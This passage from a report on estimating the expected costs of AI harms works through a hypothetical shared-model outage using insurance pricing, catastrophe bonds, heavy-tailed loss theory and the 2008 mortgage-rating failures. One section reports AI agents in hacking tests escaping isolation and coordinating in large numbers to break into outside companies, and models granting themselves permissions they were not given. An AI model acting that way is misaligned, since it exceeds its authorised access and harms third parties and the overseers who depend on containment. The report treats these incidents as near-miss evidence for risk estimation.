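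Weitzman keeps the amount people should give up today finite by setting a floor on consumption, which he links to the value of a statistical life. If that value is 100 times a person's yearly consumption, the floor is about 1% of present consumption under his assumptions. If it is 1,000 times, which he thinks may be closer to the value of civilization, the floor is 0.1%. The amount people should give up is still large, and it rises without limit as the floor is lowered.

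### Objections to the theorem

The climate economist William Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, accepts the mathematics of the dismal theorem but thinks its conditions rarely hold. He distinguishes weak from strong "tail dominance" with the example of a rule on how close to an earthquake fault people may build. Planners might start with earthquakes that happen once in a century and then add rarer ones. If the safe distance grows but settles at some value, tail dominance is weak, and the rare earthquakes affect the rule but planners can still find a best one. If the distance keeps growing, from 100 meters to 200, 400 and 1,000, tail dominance is strong and no best rule exists, which is the case the dismal theorem describes.

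Nordhaus objects most strongly to the assumption in step 4 that losing all consumption is infinitely bad. This assumption implies that the world should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision were one in 10²⁰ or far smaller. People actually accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention would be ruinously expensive. If the worst outcome is extremely bad but not infinitely so, the total is finite.

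He also argues that evidence can put an upper limit on the possible losses. For climate change, he uses ice-core records to limit the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide to about 12°C. Weitzman had anticipated this objection, arguing that even if physics limits the temperature, nobody knows how much damage the highest temperatures would do, so the possible loss remains practically unlimited.

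Past economic disasters give some evidence on the damage. Nordhaus found that output per person in 188 countries fell by more than half in about 1% of the ten-year periods between 1950 and 2007. The tail index was about 4 for all disasters and between 2 and 3 for the most extreme. These figures describe how far output shrank, so they can't simply replace the α of the outage. Nordhaus calculates that with an index of 3, the theorem would apply only if people were about twice as averse to risk as Weitzman assumes. This is reassuring about disasters like those he studied, nearly all of which left the rest of the world able to trade and send help, but it is much weaker evidence about a disaster that strikes every country at once.

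Finally, the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing can prevent the worst asteroid strikes, their expected cost may be infinite without affecting what anyone should do. *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, by Anthoff and Tol (2021), cites later work in which the result no longer holds once people in the model can cut emissions or change how much they save and invest.

Anthoff and Tol tested the theorem on three models that the US government had used to estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide. In this setting, the theorem's claim is equivalent to a tail index below 1, which is also the threshold for an infinite average outage loss. They ran each model 100,000 times with different assumptions and estimated the index from the largest results. Two models had thin tails. In the third, the index was well below 1 when the model gave nearly full weight to the distant future, and usually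 above 1 when it gave the future much less. In 2,786 published estimates from many models, they could not rule out an infinite average.

One of the thin tails comes partly from the model's design, because its builders drew the uncertain inputs from distributions with fixed upper and lower limits. A simulation of AI losses that draws every factor from between an expert's lowest and highest plausible values will have a thin tail for the same reason, so its output can't show whether the real losses have a thin tail.

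### What carries over to AI

The theorem applies to AI only where the possible loss has no known limit. Weitzman allows an exception when people have strong prior knowledge that limits the total damage, or when the risk affects only a small part of what they own. The outage mostly fits this exception. If it stays within the 4,000 client firms, they can't lose much more than their businesses are worth, so an analyst can justify a cap based on the sum of those values. The cap is doubtful only if the outage spreads to banks and payment systems.

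Human extinction and permanent loss of control over AI are different because they threaten everything people have. Jones's calculation in the previous section gives a finite answer because he values each life at a fixed amount, much as Weitzman does. Nordhaus's objections also apply to these harms, but he still ends by naming "robotic enslavement", asteroids and financial meltdowns as reasons to keep paying attention to extreme events.

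Weitzman's point about learning applies whether or not the loss has a limit. AI companies may log thousands of small failures a year and learn a lot about the typical failure, but they would still know little about the extreme ones, which may account for most of the expected cost.

### When every client fails at once

A bank that lends to 4,000 unrelated shops can expect about the same number to fail each year. But the clients in the hypothetical outage have *correlated* losses: they all depend on one model, so either none of them loses business or thousands do.

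Suppose an insurer covers all 4,000 firms. The insured loss of $1.5 billion comes to $375,000 a firm, and each firm has a 2% chance of an outage in any year. The expected annual claim is therefore $7,500 a firm, or $30 million in total. The expected total would be the same if each firm had its own model and the models failed independently.

The insurer also needs money for bad years. Suppose it wants to be able to pay every claim in 199 years out of 200. If the firms fail independently, about 80 have an outage in an average year and about 104 in a very bad one, and those 104 outages cost $39 million. If the firms share one model, the insurer needs the full $1.5 billion. In either case, it must raise whatever the $30 million of expected claims doesn't cover. If investors want an extra 8% a year for putting their capital at risk, the premium is the expected claims plus 8% of that capital, leaving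 out the insurer's other costs.

| How the firms depend on AI (invented) | Expected claims per year | Money needed for a bad year | Premium per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm has its own model | $30 million | $39 million | $31 million |
| Two models serve 2,000 firms each | $30 million | $750 million | $88 million |
| One model serves all 4,000 firms | $30 million | $1.5 billion | $148 million |

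Correlation doesn't change the expected cost, but it makes the premium almost five times as high. An analyst who used the $148 million premium as an estimate of the expected insured loss would therefore overstate that loss. An insurer can reduce the extra cost by using the same capital to cover unrelated risks, such as hurricanes, or it can exclude the loss from its policies, as insurers did with terrorism after 2001.

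Splitting the firms between two models halves the money needed for a bad year, but only if the models fail independently. If both run on the same cloud provider, a failure there would stop all 4,000 firms.

The expected cost stays the same only if each firm loses the same amount whether it fails alone or with others. A firm would probably lose less if it failed alone. The previous section assumed that customers would buy some of what they missed from competitors, which they can't do if the competitors depend on the same model. Correlation can therefore raise the average loss to society as well as the premium.

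### Losses that cause further losses

One harm can make another more likely. Criminals might attack firms whose staff are working without their usual systems, or an outage at hospitals might delay the response to a disease. Unlike correlation, this always raises the expected cost if the total doesn't already include the further harms.

Suppose that one outage in five leads to another harm of the same size, and that one in five of those leads to a third, and so on. The expected number of harms for each outage is

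1 + 0.2 + 0.2² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 1.25

so the expected cost rises from $200 million to $250 million a year. If each harm had an even chance of causing another, the cost would be $400 million. At 90% it would be $2 billion, and at 95% it would be $4 billion. The estimate is not very sensitive to this chance while it is small, but it becomes extremely sensitive as the chance approaches one.

When one harm triggers others, the analyst has to decide where to count the later ones. If the list already includes a cyberattack scenario whose frequency covers attacks that follow an outage, adding those attacks to the outage's losses would count them twice. The simplest method is to base each harm's frequency only on cases where it starts on its own, and to add the losses from later harms to the harm that started the chain.

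### Why catastrophes cannot be valued one at a time

Expected losses in money can always be added together, but the amounts people would pay to avoid them cannot once the losses are large enough to make a whole society poorer. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this with an example of two disasters, each certain to halve consumption at some future date.

If only one disaster threatened, society would give up as much as 33% of its consumption, now and at the future date, to prevent it. If both threaten, preventing one is worth 40%, because the other will leave people poorer, and poorer people value each remaining unit of consumption more. Preventing both is worth 60% rather than 80%, because each further sacrifice is more painful when people have already given up a large part of their consumption.

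Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35%. Each project is worth 40%, so it seems to pass the usual cost-benefit test. But after society has paid for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what is left, which is less than the cost. Society does best by preventing one and accepting the other, although preventing both is still better than preventing neither.

Martin and Pindyck then apply a fuller version of the model to seven real dangers: a deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. With moderate aversion to risk, the values of preventing each danger alone add up to 46% of consumption, but preventing all seven is worth only 34%. The best choice is to prevent five and accept climate change and earthquakes. With stronger aversion to risk, preventing a climate catastrophe becomes worthwhile, but preventing bioterrorism and storms no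 longer is. They describe their inputs as speculative, so the specific choices matter less than how easily they change with the assumptions.

The model also has to exclude very heavy-tailed distributions of disaster sizes, because it gives no finite answer for them. It therefore doesn't cover the case that most concerned Weitzman.

The same reasoning applies to AI, though it is not among the seven dangers. The $10 billion outage is small enough to value alone, at about 0.03% of a year's US output, but an engineered pandemic or a collapse of the financial system is too large for that. If a government separately estimated what it should pay to prevent each of ten AI catastrophes and added the estimates, the total could be more than its citizens would ever give up. Martin and Pindyck also note that many small projects can together be large enough to cause the same problem.

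Some precautions reduce several harms at once. Martin and Pindyck treat two catastrophes as one if the same policy prevents both, as might be the case for nuclear terrorism and bioterrorism. Better security against the theft of AI models, for example, might make both cyberattacks and engineered pathogens less likely. An analyst should compare the cost of that security with the total reduction in expected losses from both harms, because the cost might exceed the reduction from either one alone.

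### Ways to report the result

When losses are heavy-tailed, no single number describes them well. The table compares several measures for the invented outage at two tail indexes, with losses capped at $10 trillion.

| Measure of the yearly loss (invented) | α = 2 | α = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $0 | $0 |
| Mean (the expected cost) | $200 million | $630 million |
| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 100 | $7.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
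| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 1,000 | $22 billion | $76 billion |
| Loss exceeded in 1 year in 10,000 | $71 billion | $620 billion |
| Average of the worst 1% of years | $14 billion | $57 billion |

The median yearly loss is useless here because most years have no outage, which makes it zero. The mean is right for adding harms together or comparing a precaution's benefit with its cost, but it doesn't show whether the loss comes in small yearly amounts or in one disaster. It is also the figure that depends most on the cap.

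An *exceedance curve* shows the chance that the yearly loss will exceed any given amount. The three middle rows of loss figures are points on this curve, and the cap doesn't affect them because all three are far below $10 trillion. The curve helps an insurer decide how much capital to hold, but a single point on it doesn't show how much worse the losses beyond that point could be. The two columns look similar at 1 year in 100, although the losses beyond that point are about four times larger on average in the right-hand column. The average loss in the worst 1% of years, which insurers call a *tail average*, shows this difference, but like the mean, it depends on the cap.

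These measures all assume a single model, so the analyst should also show how the answer varies across models. With the 2% frequency and the $10 trillion cap unchanged, the expected cost is $200 million a year at α = 2, $300 million at 1.5, $630 million at 1.1 and $860 million at 1. Averaging the four would require weights that no data can settle, and the heaviest tails would contribute most of the average. Publishing the range is more honest, along with the cap, the reason for choosing it, and a few points from the exceedance curve.

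### An allowance for unlisted harms

The total still leaves out harms that nobody has described. Carpenter and colleagues point out that history would reveal every possible harm if people could wait forever, but an analyst needs a figure now.

A simple way to account for missing harms is to add a percentage to the total for the listed ones. As a starting point, the two teams in Section 2 listed 50 different harms between them, and comparing their lists implied that about 10 more were missing. Suppose the 50 listed harms have a total expected cost of $2 billion a year, another invented figure. If the missing harms cost as much on average as the listed ones, the allowance is 20%, or $400 million a year. In the version where 30 harms were really missing, the allowance should have been 60%, or $1.2 billion a year.

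The weakest part of this calculation, more than the number of missing harms, is the assumption that they would cost as much on average as the listed ones. They may cost less, because people notice the most alarming possibilities first, or more, because nobody has prepared for them. If the costs of different harms have a heavy tail, the average cost of 50 harms is a poor guide to the cost of the next 10.

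Any allowance is therefore a judgement, even when a formula produces it. The analyst should put it on a separate line and state the rule behind it, so that a reader who prefers 0% or 100% can change the total. Using the same rule for every developer also prevents an analyst from adjusting the allowance to reach a total chosen in advance. But a uniform percentage gives a larger allowance to a developer that has listed its harms thoroughly than to one that has barely looked. Setting the percentage higher when two independent lists overlap less would partly correct this, since a careless search usually leaves more for a second team to find.

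## Checking the estimate against incidents, insurance prices and bonds

Nothing observed yet can confirm the estimate of $200 million a year for the hypothetical outage, but an analyst can compare parts of it with incident records, insurance premiums and bond yields. Incident records mostly show how often incidents happen, while premiums and yields combine frequency, severity and the price of bearing risk.

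### Incident counts and recorded losses

The MIT AI Risk Initiative recorded 179 harmful incidents involving AI in 2023, 307 in 2024 and 453 in 2025, according to IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026), which summarizes a report by the insurer Allianz Commercial. The insurance economist Martin Eling found yearly growth of 29.7% to 62.2% in four databases of incidents and lawsuits. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why AI Risks Are Harder to Insure Than Traditional Cyber Risks* reports his caution that the growth partly reflects reporting habits and wider use of AI, and that the counts are not estimates of insurance losses.

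In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to adjust incident counts for wider use of AI. Their report comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which insures and certifies AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision). Each year from 2023 to 2025, their index of incidents roughly doubled and their index of usage grew about 4.5-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the period. They consider the data too noisy for strong conclusions. Even if the rate did fall, the total number of incidents still roughly doubled each year, and the expected cost depends on that total.

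Records of losses are scarcer than records of incidents. Allianz is tracking claims that could easily cost insurers about $100 million in total, including claims over allegedly defective vehicle safety systems and misleading statements to shareholders about AI. AI would not yet rank among the top 20 causes of loss for commercial insurers. The true total is probably higher, because insurers may record a loss as a cyber or product liability claim without knowing that AI was involved. Incidents and lawsuits also involve different harms. In RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), misinformation dominates the incidents, while the lawsuits are concentrated on intellectual property.

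A developer can use incident records to test only its estimates of common harms and of the common steps that lead to rare ones, so a recorded total of $100 million doesn't contradict an expected cost of $200 million a year for an outage that has never happened. The estimate for the outage assumes two serious faults a year, or six in three years. At that rate, the chance of twelve or more in three years is 2%, so a developer that logged twelve would have good reason to raise the estimate.

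### Break-ins by AI agents under test

In July 2026, AI agents in a hacking test at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported in September that Anthropic had disclosed a fourth hacking incident.

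These accounts measure the break-ins by the number of agents, messages and affected systems, not in dollars. They are most useful as records of *near misses*, events that complete some of the steps toward a severe loss without causing one. After these break-ins, one in a thousand a year is no longer a credible estimate of the chance that an AI agent will escape a test and enter another company's systems. Anthropic's registration statement for its planned share sale also describes models "granting themselves permissions they had not been given", according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*.

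However, five incidents in a year don't establish how often such incidents happen when AI agents are in ordinary use. In a hacking test, testers instruct an agent to attack something. Several of the incidents may also share a cause, such as a mistake in setting up the tests. Developers tighten their tests after a near miss, which may make another less likely.

The chance that an incident goes on to cause a severe loss remains almost as uncertain as before. Even if none of the five incidents caused one, that would rule out only chances above about 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If each incident had a 45% chance of causing a severe loss, none of the five would do so about 5% of the time (0.55⁵).

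Near misses are even less informative about severity. Suppose the developer in the invented case withdraws a faulty update after it has halted 40 firms for one day. At $580,000 per firm per day, the firms lose about $23 million of business. The full outage halts 100 times as many firms for three times as long, so scaling up gives its $7 billion of lost business. But the calculation leaves out that the loss per firm is probably higher when competitors fail too. A one-day failure at 40 firms might also kill nobody, in which case it could not be used to predict the 300 deaths in the full outage.

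### How little a clean record rules out

The 82% chance of a decade without an outage, given in Section 1, comes from a general formula. At a constant frequency λ, the chance of no event in T years is

e^(−λT)

This chance falls to 5% when λT is about 3. Dividing 3 by the number of quiet years therefore gives the highest frequency consistent with the record at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this shortcut the *rule of three*.

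| Years without an outage | Chance of this record at 2% a year | Highest frequency still open at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 1 a year |
| 10 | 82% | 0.3 a year |
| 50 | 37% | 0.06 a year |
| 150 | 5% | 0.02 a year |

Three years without an incident rule out only frequencies above about one a year, which hardly anyone would have proposed. Ruling out frequencies above 2% a year would take 150 years without an incident, far longer than any AI model will stay in use.

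Rapid growth in usage makes the record even weaker evidence. If the chance of an outage rises in proportion to usage, and usage grows 4.5-fold each year as in the index above, the three years together contain only about 1.3 years of use at the latest level (1 + 1/4.5 + 1/4.5²). The record then rules out only frequencies above about 2.4 outages a year. Pooling the records of several developers gives more evidence. Trout and colleagues report that three companies supply the models for over 80% of deployments. If outages at the three companies were independent and equally likely, three years without an outage at each would count as nine years of evidence, which would rule out only frequencies above one outage every three years for each company.

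A record without outages should still lower the estimate a little. Suppose an analyst considers annual frequencies of 1%, 2% and 4% equally likely, which gives an average of 2.33% and an expected cost of $233 million a year. Three years without an outage are slightly more likely at the lower frequencies, so reweighting the three figures reduces the average to 2.29%. Ten such years reduce it to 2.18%. If an outage happened in the third year, the average would rise to about 3%, or $300 million a year. A single outage would change the estimated frequency far more than a decade without one, and it would also provide the first direct evidence of severity.

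### Exclusions and small limits

Most insurers have so far avoided pricing AI risk, although they have a financial reason to judge it well and their prices might be a better check than a short record of incidents. Trout and colleagues report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents is in *silent coverage*, meaning policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it. The premiums for those policies contain no separate charge for AI that an analyst could use.

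Many insurers are preparing to exclude AI from general liability policies. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 states, Bloomberg Law reports. The number of insurers is much smaller, presumably because they file separately in each state. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counts more than 60 in 2026. It also cites a report that state regulators approved over 80% of the requests to exclude AI.

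Filing an exclusion gives an insurer the right to use it later. The insurer AIG told a regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. Insurers may also exclude a risk because they know too little about it. CSIS argues that they don't know which models their clients run, what the clients use them for, or whether the claimed safeguards exist. The exclusions are therefore good evidence that insurers don't want to cover AI at current premiums, but insurers would have reason to file them whether the expected cost of the hypothetical outage was $20 million or $2 billion a year.

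Insurers that do cover AI offer small amounts. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. That is 0.5% of the loss from the invented outage. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million of coverage. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that the insurance industry may lack the capacity and expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident, according to the National Law Review. The warning is weak evidence of how likely such an incident is, because a company selling shares has good reason to disclose every serious risk, since investors may sue over one it left out.

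Insurers' lack of capacity is evidence about the largest possible loss rather than the average loss. A loss of $100 billion that happens once in 10,000 years has an expected cost of only $10 million a year, yet no insurer could pay it. AI Central reports that Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company. He thinks they can't price a fault in a shared model that causes thousands of claims at once. The invented outage closely resembles that case.

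In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions and reached a similar conclusion. Insurers advertise coverage for some threats, such as false statements by a chatbot or a gradual decline in a model's accuracy. They found that the clearest new obstacle to insurance was the failure of a model that many firms share. They relied on public descriptions of coverage, and the actual contracts may cover less.

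The closest product to insurance against the invented outage may be the cloud outage coverage that AIG launched with Parametrix, the firm that estimated the CrowdStrike losses (Willard, 2026, *AIG launches parametric cloud outage insurance working with Parametrix*). This coverage is *parametric*, meaning that it pays when a measurable event happens, without requiring the client to prove the full loss. Its premiums would be a Level 2 input for the invented outage, because they are observable prices for a similar risk. An analyst would still have to judge how much more or less often an AI model fails than a cloud service.

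### The AIUC's $100 billion catastrophe

Trout and colleagues describe a worst-case scenario in which an AI catastrophe does about $100 billion in direct damage, leading insurers to withdraw coverage, businesses to stop adopting AI and investors to sell. They write that such a catastrophe could cost the US economy several trillion dollars. The $100 billion is an assumption of the scenario, but PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) presents it as an estimate. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Mark Rosanes more accurately calls it "a risk scenario, not a forecast".

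The scenario gives a severity but no frequency, so it isn't enough to calculate an expected cost. The direct damage would add $2 billion a year to the expected cost if the annual probability were 2%, and $100 million a year if it were 0.1%.

The report supports its figure of several trillion dollars by comparing it with studies of cyber catastrophes and with the attacks of September 11, 2001. It puts the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, or about 2.7 times the $56 billion from deaths and property damage. At that ratio, $100 billion of direct damage would mean a total cost of $270 billion, so the attacks give little support to a figure of several trillion. That figure may still be right, because the US economy depends heavily on investment in AI.

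Another of the company's figures comes with its calculation. The AIUC estimates that poor insurance could cost the United States about $200 billion of output by slowing the adoption of AI. The calculation has four steps:

1. US output is $30 trillion and grows by 2% a year without AI, reaching about $36.6 trillion in ten years.
2. AI raises that output by 5.4%, or about $1.97 trillion, according to the International Monetary Fund (IMF).
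3. This gain is proportional to the country's score on an IMF index of readiness for AI, which is now 0.77.
4. Poor insurance lowers the score to 0.71 and good insurance raises it to 0.79, which changes the gain by about $205 billion.

The changes in step 4 are the company's assumptions, not observed values, and doubling both would double the answer. The result also measures lost benefits from AI, not harm that AI causes, so it doesn't belong in a total of expected harms.

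The AIUC would profit if more firms bought AI insurance. According to PYMNTS, some people in the industry call the AIUC's warnings overblown and part of a campaign to sell new products. The report lists co-authors from insurers, universities, Anthropic and OpenAI, but states that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim. Similar caution applies to the claim, which insurers specializing in AI made to reporters, that the biggest AI companies could face liabilities of tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

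### Why a premium is not an expected cost

Suppose insurers did cover the invented outage and an analyst could see the premium. In the previous section, the premium was $148 million a year, well above the expected claims of $30 million, mostly because investors wanted an 8% return on the insurer's capital. An analyst who sees only the premium has to guess that return before estimating how often such an outage would happen.

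| Return that investors want | Expected claims per year | Implied frequency | Implied expected cost to society (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | $61 million | 4.1% | $410 million |
| 8% | $30 million | 2% | $200 million |
| 9% | $14 million | 0.9% | $92 million |

Changing the required return by three percentage points changes the implied frequency more than fourfold. The same premium is consistent with almost the whole 1% to 4% range that seemed reasonable in Section 1.

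The last column also depends on knowing that insurers would pay 15% of the total loss. With a limit of $50 million, an insurer pays the same amount whether an outage costs $1 billion or $100 billion, so the premium doesn't reflect how bad the worst outages are. Exclusions also remove some losses from the premium. Trout and colleagues report that insurers currently control the risk of simultaneous claims partly by excluding large outages at AI model suppliers. The premium for a typical AI policy may therefore leave out the invented outage.

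A buyer's finances also limit the premium it will pay. Suppose the developer has $3 billion in assets and a court could hold it liable for the full $10 billion. It can't lose more than it owns, so a 2% annual chance of bankruptcy costs its shareholders an expected $60 million a year. They would have little reason to pay for coverage of the other $7 billion, which would protect only the people the developer harmed. How much coverage developers buy also depends on which losses the law makes them pay for.

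Premiums for AI coverage are partly mark-to-model in any case. Trout and colleagues propose a formula that, in simplified form, is

premium = (expected loss × adjustments) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

The adjustments cover the type of AI system, the industry that uses it and the risk of many claims at once. Until insurers have enough claims data, Trout and colleagues would estimate the frequency from simulations of normal use and the worst losses from attempts to make the system fail. If an analyst used the same tests to estimate the expected cost, a premium close to that estimate would only weakly confirm it.

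### How an AI catastrophe bond would pay out

Some insurers pass extreme risks on to investors through *catastrophe bonds*. Investors in these bonds earn high interest but lose some or all of their money if a specified disaster happens. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (AI Frontiers, 2026), Reti and Weil propose that AI developers sell such bonds. A separate company would hold the investors' money in safe assets as collateral, and the developer would pay the investors a yearly *coupon*. If a defined catastrophe happened, the company would release some or all of the collateral to pay for the damage. Otherwise, the investors would get their money back when the bond matured.

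The bond needs a *trigger*, a rule for when it pays. Reti and Weil consider three kinds. A court award of damages would be accurate but slow. A measurable event would allow quick payment, but someone has to choose an event that reliably indicates a catastrophe. A threshold for AI losses across the whole industry would avoid disputes over which developer was at fault, though it would weaken each developer's reason to be careful. They suggest combining these, for example by setting the money aside after a measurable failure and paying it out once a court confirms liability.

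A measurable trigger would be easy to write for the invented outage. The bond might pay if the model was unusable at 1,000 or more firms for at least 24 hours. A trigger for loss of control over an AI system would be much harder to write, because people might disagree about whether control had been lost.

Reti and Weil would also link each developer's coupon to an independent index of its safety practices, so that safer developers paid less. They suggest that five large developers could each pay about $10 million a year. At a coupon of 10% to 14%, the combined $50 million a year would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral, which would cover at most 5% of the loss from the hypothetical outage.

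No one appears to have issued a bond that covers harm caused by AI models. The nearest examples are bonds that cover cyberattacks, but these provide only about 0.5% of the coverage in the cyber insurance market, according to Trout and colleagues. The fund manager Man Group thinks existing cyber bonds can withstand the disruption from Claude Mythos, Anthropic's hacking-capable model (Willard, 2026, *Existing cyber cat bonds structured to withstand Claude Mythos turbulence*). If so, their prices may contain little information about AI risk. Singh's *Why insurers are turning to hedge funds* reports that insurers are also considering bonds of up to $1 billion for data centers, mainly to cover earthquakes and hurricanes.

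The history of terrorism bonds suggests that an AI bond could take a long time to appear. The first catastrophe bond to cover terrorism in the United States came in 2026, almost 25 years after September 11, and gave the insurer AXA XL $67.5 million of protection (Evans 2026, *AXA XL's new catastrophe bond*).

### Turning a bond's price into a probability

The *spread* on a catastrophe bond is the interest investors receive above the return on safe assets. It has to cover their expected loss and reward them for taking the risk. Reti and Weil write it as

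spread = expected loss + (risk multiple × expected loss)

with the expected loss as a percentage of the collateral. They assume an expected loss of 2% a year and a risk multiple of 4 to 6, so the coupon is between 10% and 14%. Past catastrophe bonds had multiples of roughly 2 to 5, with higher ones for new or poorly understood risks. The bond market usually defines the multiple as the whole spread divided by the expected loss, and on that definition Reti and Weil's range is 5 to 7.

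If the bond loses all its collateral whenever the trigger occurs, the implied yearly probability is the spread divided by (1 + the risk multiple). The table applies this formula to the invented outage, using a bond with a 12% spread.

| Risk multiple | Implied probability per year | Implied expected cost of the outage (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | $1.2 billion |
| 2 | 4% | $400 million |
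| 5 | 2% | $200 million |
| 7 | 1.5% | $150 million |

Treating the spread itself as the probability of the outage would give an estimate six times as high as using a multiple of 5. If the trigger releases only half the collateral on average, each probability in the table doubles.

The multiple also changes when the risk doesn't. Catastrophe bonds paid about 6.5% above US Treasury rates in early 2026, down from about 11% in early 2023, as more money flowed into the market (Bloomberg's *Hedge Fund Fermat Calls Surge in Cat-Bond Sales Breathtaking*). An analyst who assumed a constant multiple would conclude that disasters had become about 40% less likely. The price can also move during a single sale, without any new information about the risk. Olympus Insurance, in Florida, announced that its first hurricane bond was initially marketed at 7.75% to 8.50% but sold at 6.25% because of strong demand.

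An AI bond would probably need an unusually high multiple because an AI catastrophe, unlike a hurricane, would probably cause AI shares to fall just as the bondholders lost their money. Hurricanes have little effect on the stock market. Reti and Weil suggest that investors could offset the added risk by betting against technology shares, although that would cost money too.

At first, the price would also come from a model. Investors in a hurricane bond usually start from an expected loss calculated by a specialist firm. When Mangrove Property Insurance sold its first bond, for example, it named Moody's as the "modeling agent". Reti and Weil's 2% is their own assumption. If investors accepted it and demanded a multiple of 5, the bond would have a spread of 12%. An analyst who divided that by six would get back the assumed 2%, so a match with the analyst's own estimate would not confirm it.

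Trading could make the price more informative over time, if investors with better information bought or sold the bond. Trout and colleagues doubt this would work well, because the bond is complicated and AI companies know far more about their models than investors do. Reti and Weil argue that even a failed sale would be informative, since it might mean the risk is higher than developers or regulators had assumed. But investors might also refuse to buy because the bond's trigger was unclear, or because they agreed with the reinsurer Gen Re that the extreme tail has no price.

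Two bonds on the same harm would provide more information than one. Suppose one bond pays if an outage costs at least $5 billion, and another pays only if it costs at least $20 billion. In the previous section's model, every outage reaches the first threshold. At a tail index of 2, one outage in 16 reaches the second, but at 1.1, more than one in five does. If both bonds had the same risk multiple, the ratio of their spreads would help show how heavy the tail is. But investors usually demand a higher multiple for the more remote risk, which would make the tail look heavier than it is.

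### Forecasting markets and share prices

A forecasting market could offer a contract that pays $1 if the outage happens within a year. If the contract trades at 2 cents, the implied probability is roughly 2%. But traders have little incentive to correct errors in small probabilities. A trader who believes the true chance is 0.5% could sell the contract for 2 cents, deposit 98 cents as security, and expect a profit of 1.5 cents, or about 1.5% in a year. If a savings account pays more, the trader has no reason to make the trade, and the price can stay four times too high. A market is even less useful for estimating the chance of human extinction, because nobody would be alive to collect the payout.

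Share prices involve much more money, but they reflect expected losses to shareholders rather than to society. In the invented case, the developer's expected liability is only $2 million a year. Even if the developer had to bear the full $200 million a year, the present value would be about $2 billion at a discount rate of 10%. That is 0.4% of the value of a $500 billion developer, less than many shares move on an ordinary day. A fall in the share price after a real outage would be easier to see, but part of it would reflect customers moving to competitors, which costs the developer much more than it costs society.

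## How model-based estimates fared in finance, nuclear power and hurricane insurance

People in other fields have also had to rely on models because they couldn't estimate risk well enough from past losses, and some of them later found out how accurate the models were. The best-documented cases are mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis, nuclear reactors since the 1970s, and American hurricanes since 1992.

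### Mortgage securities and the crisis of 2008

A bank can pool thousands of mortgages and sell the right to the payments in slices called *tranches*. Losses from defaults hit the lowest tranche first and reach the top one only after wiping out all the others. Before the crisis, banks also pooled tranches from many such deals and sliced them again to create *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs). Rating agencies used statistical models to decide how much of each CDO deserved AAA, the grade for the safest investments.

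The safety of a top tranche depends heavily on whether borrowers default at the same time. Suppose a pool holds 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default, and the top tranche loses money only if more than 15 default. If defaults are independent, the chance of a loss is about 1 in 27,000. Now suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that house prices fall nationwide. Each borrower's chance of default is 25% if they fall and about 2.8% if they don't. Each mortgage still has a 5% chance of default overall, but the top tranche now has a 10% chance of losing money.

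In *The Economics of Structured Finance*, Coval, Jurek and Stafford (2008) found that modest errors in estimates of default risk and correlation were enough to make an AAA security reasonably likely to default. Slicing the pools into collateralized debt obligations made the errors larger. They conclude that the rating agencies would have needed extraordinary confidence in their estimates to justify most of the high ratings.

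Past default rates gave no warning of the losses on AAA-rated mortgage securities. By September 2007, the default rate on those that Standard & Poor's (S&P) had originally rated AAA was only 0.04%, according to a US Senate report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. House prices had risen for most of the period behind that figure, so it contained almost no evidence of what would happen when they fell everywhere at once. For one type of AAA-rated CDO from 2006, the default rate was 5,000 times what S&P had predicted, according to the consultancy Fideres. The ratio is so large partly because the prediction was so close to zero. It must have been 0.02% or lower, since no default rate can exceed 100%.

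The agencies' departures from their own models were also a cause. Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 and found that the AAA tranches were 12.1% larger than the rating agency's model implied. They also found that 91.2% of the AAA notes met only the agency's default standard for AA, the next grade down. Issuers of securities have paid the agencies for ratings since 1970, which gives an agency that depends on those fees a reason to be generous.

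In *Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009) put more of the blame on models that failed to account for how a weak economy makes borrowers default together. They point out that more than 80% of tranches were each rated by two or three agencies, which left issuers less room to pick the most generous agency. Both explanations can be true, because an agency that issuers pay has little reason to look for an error that makes its ratings too high.

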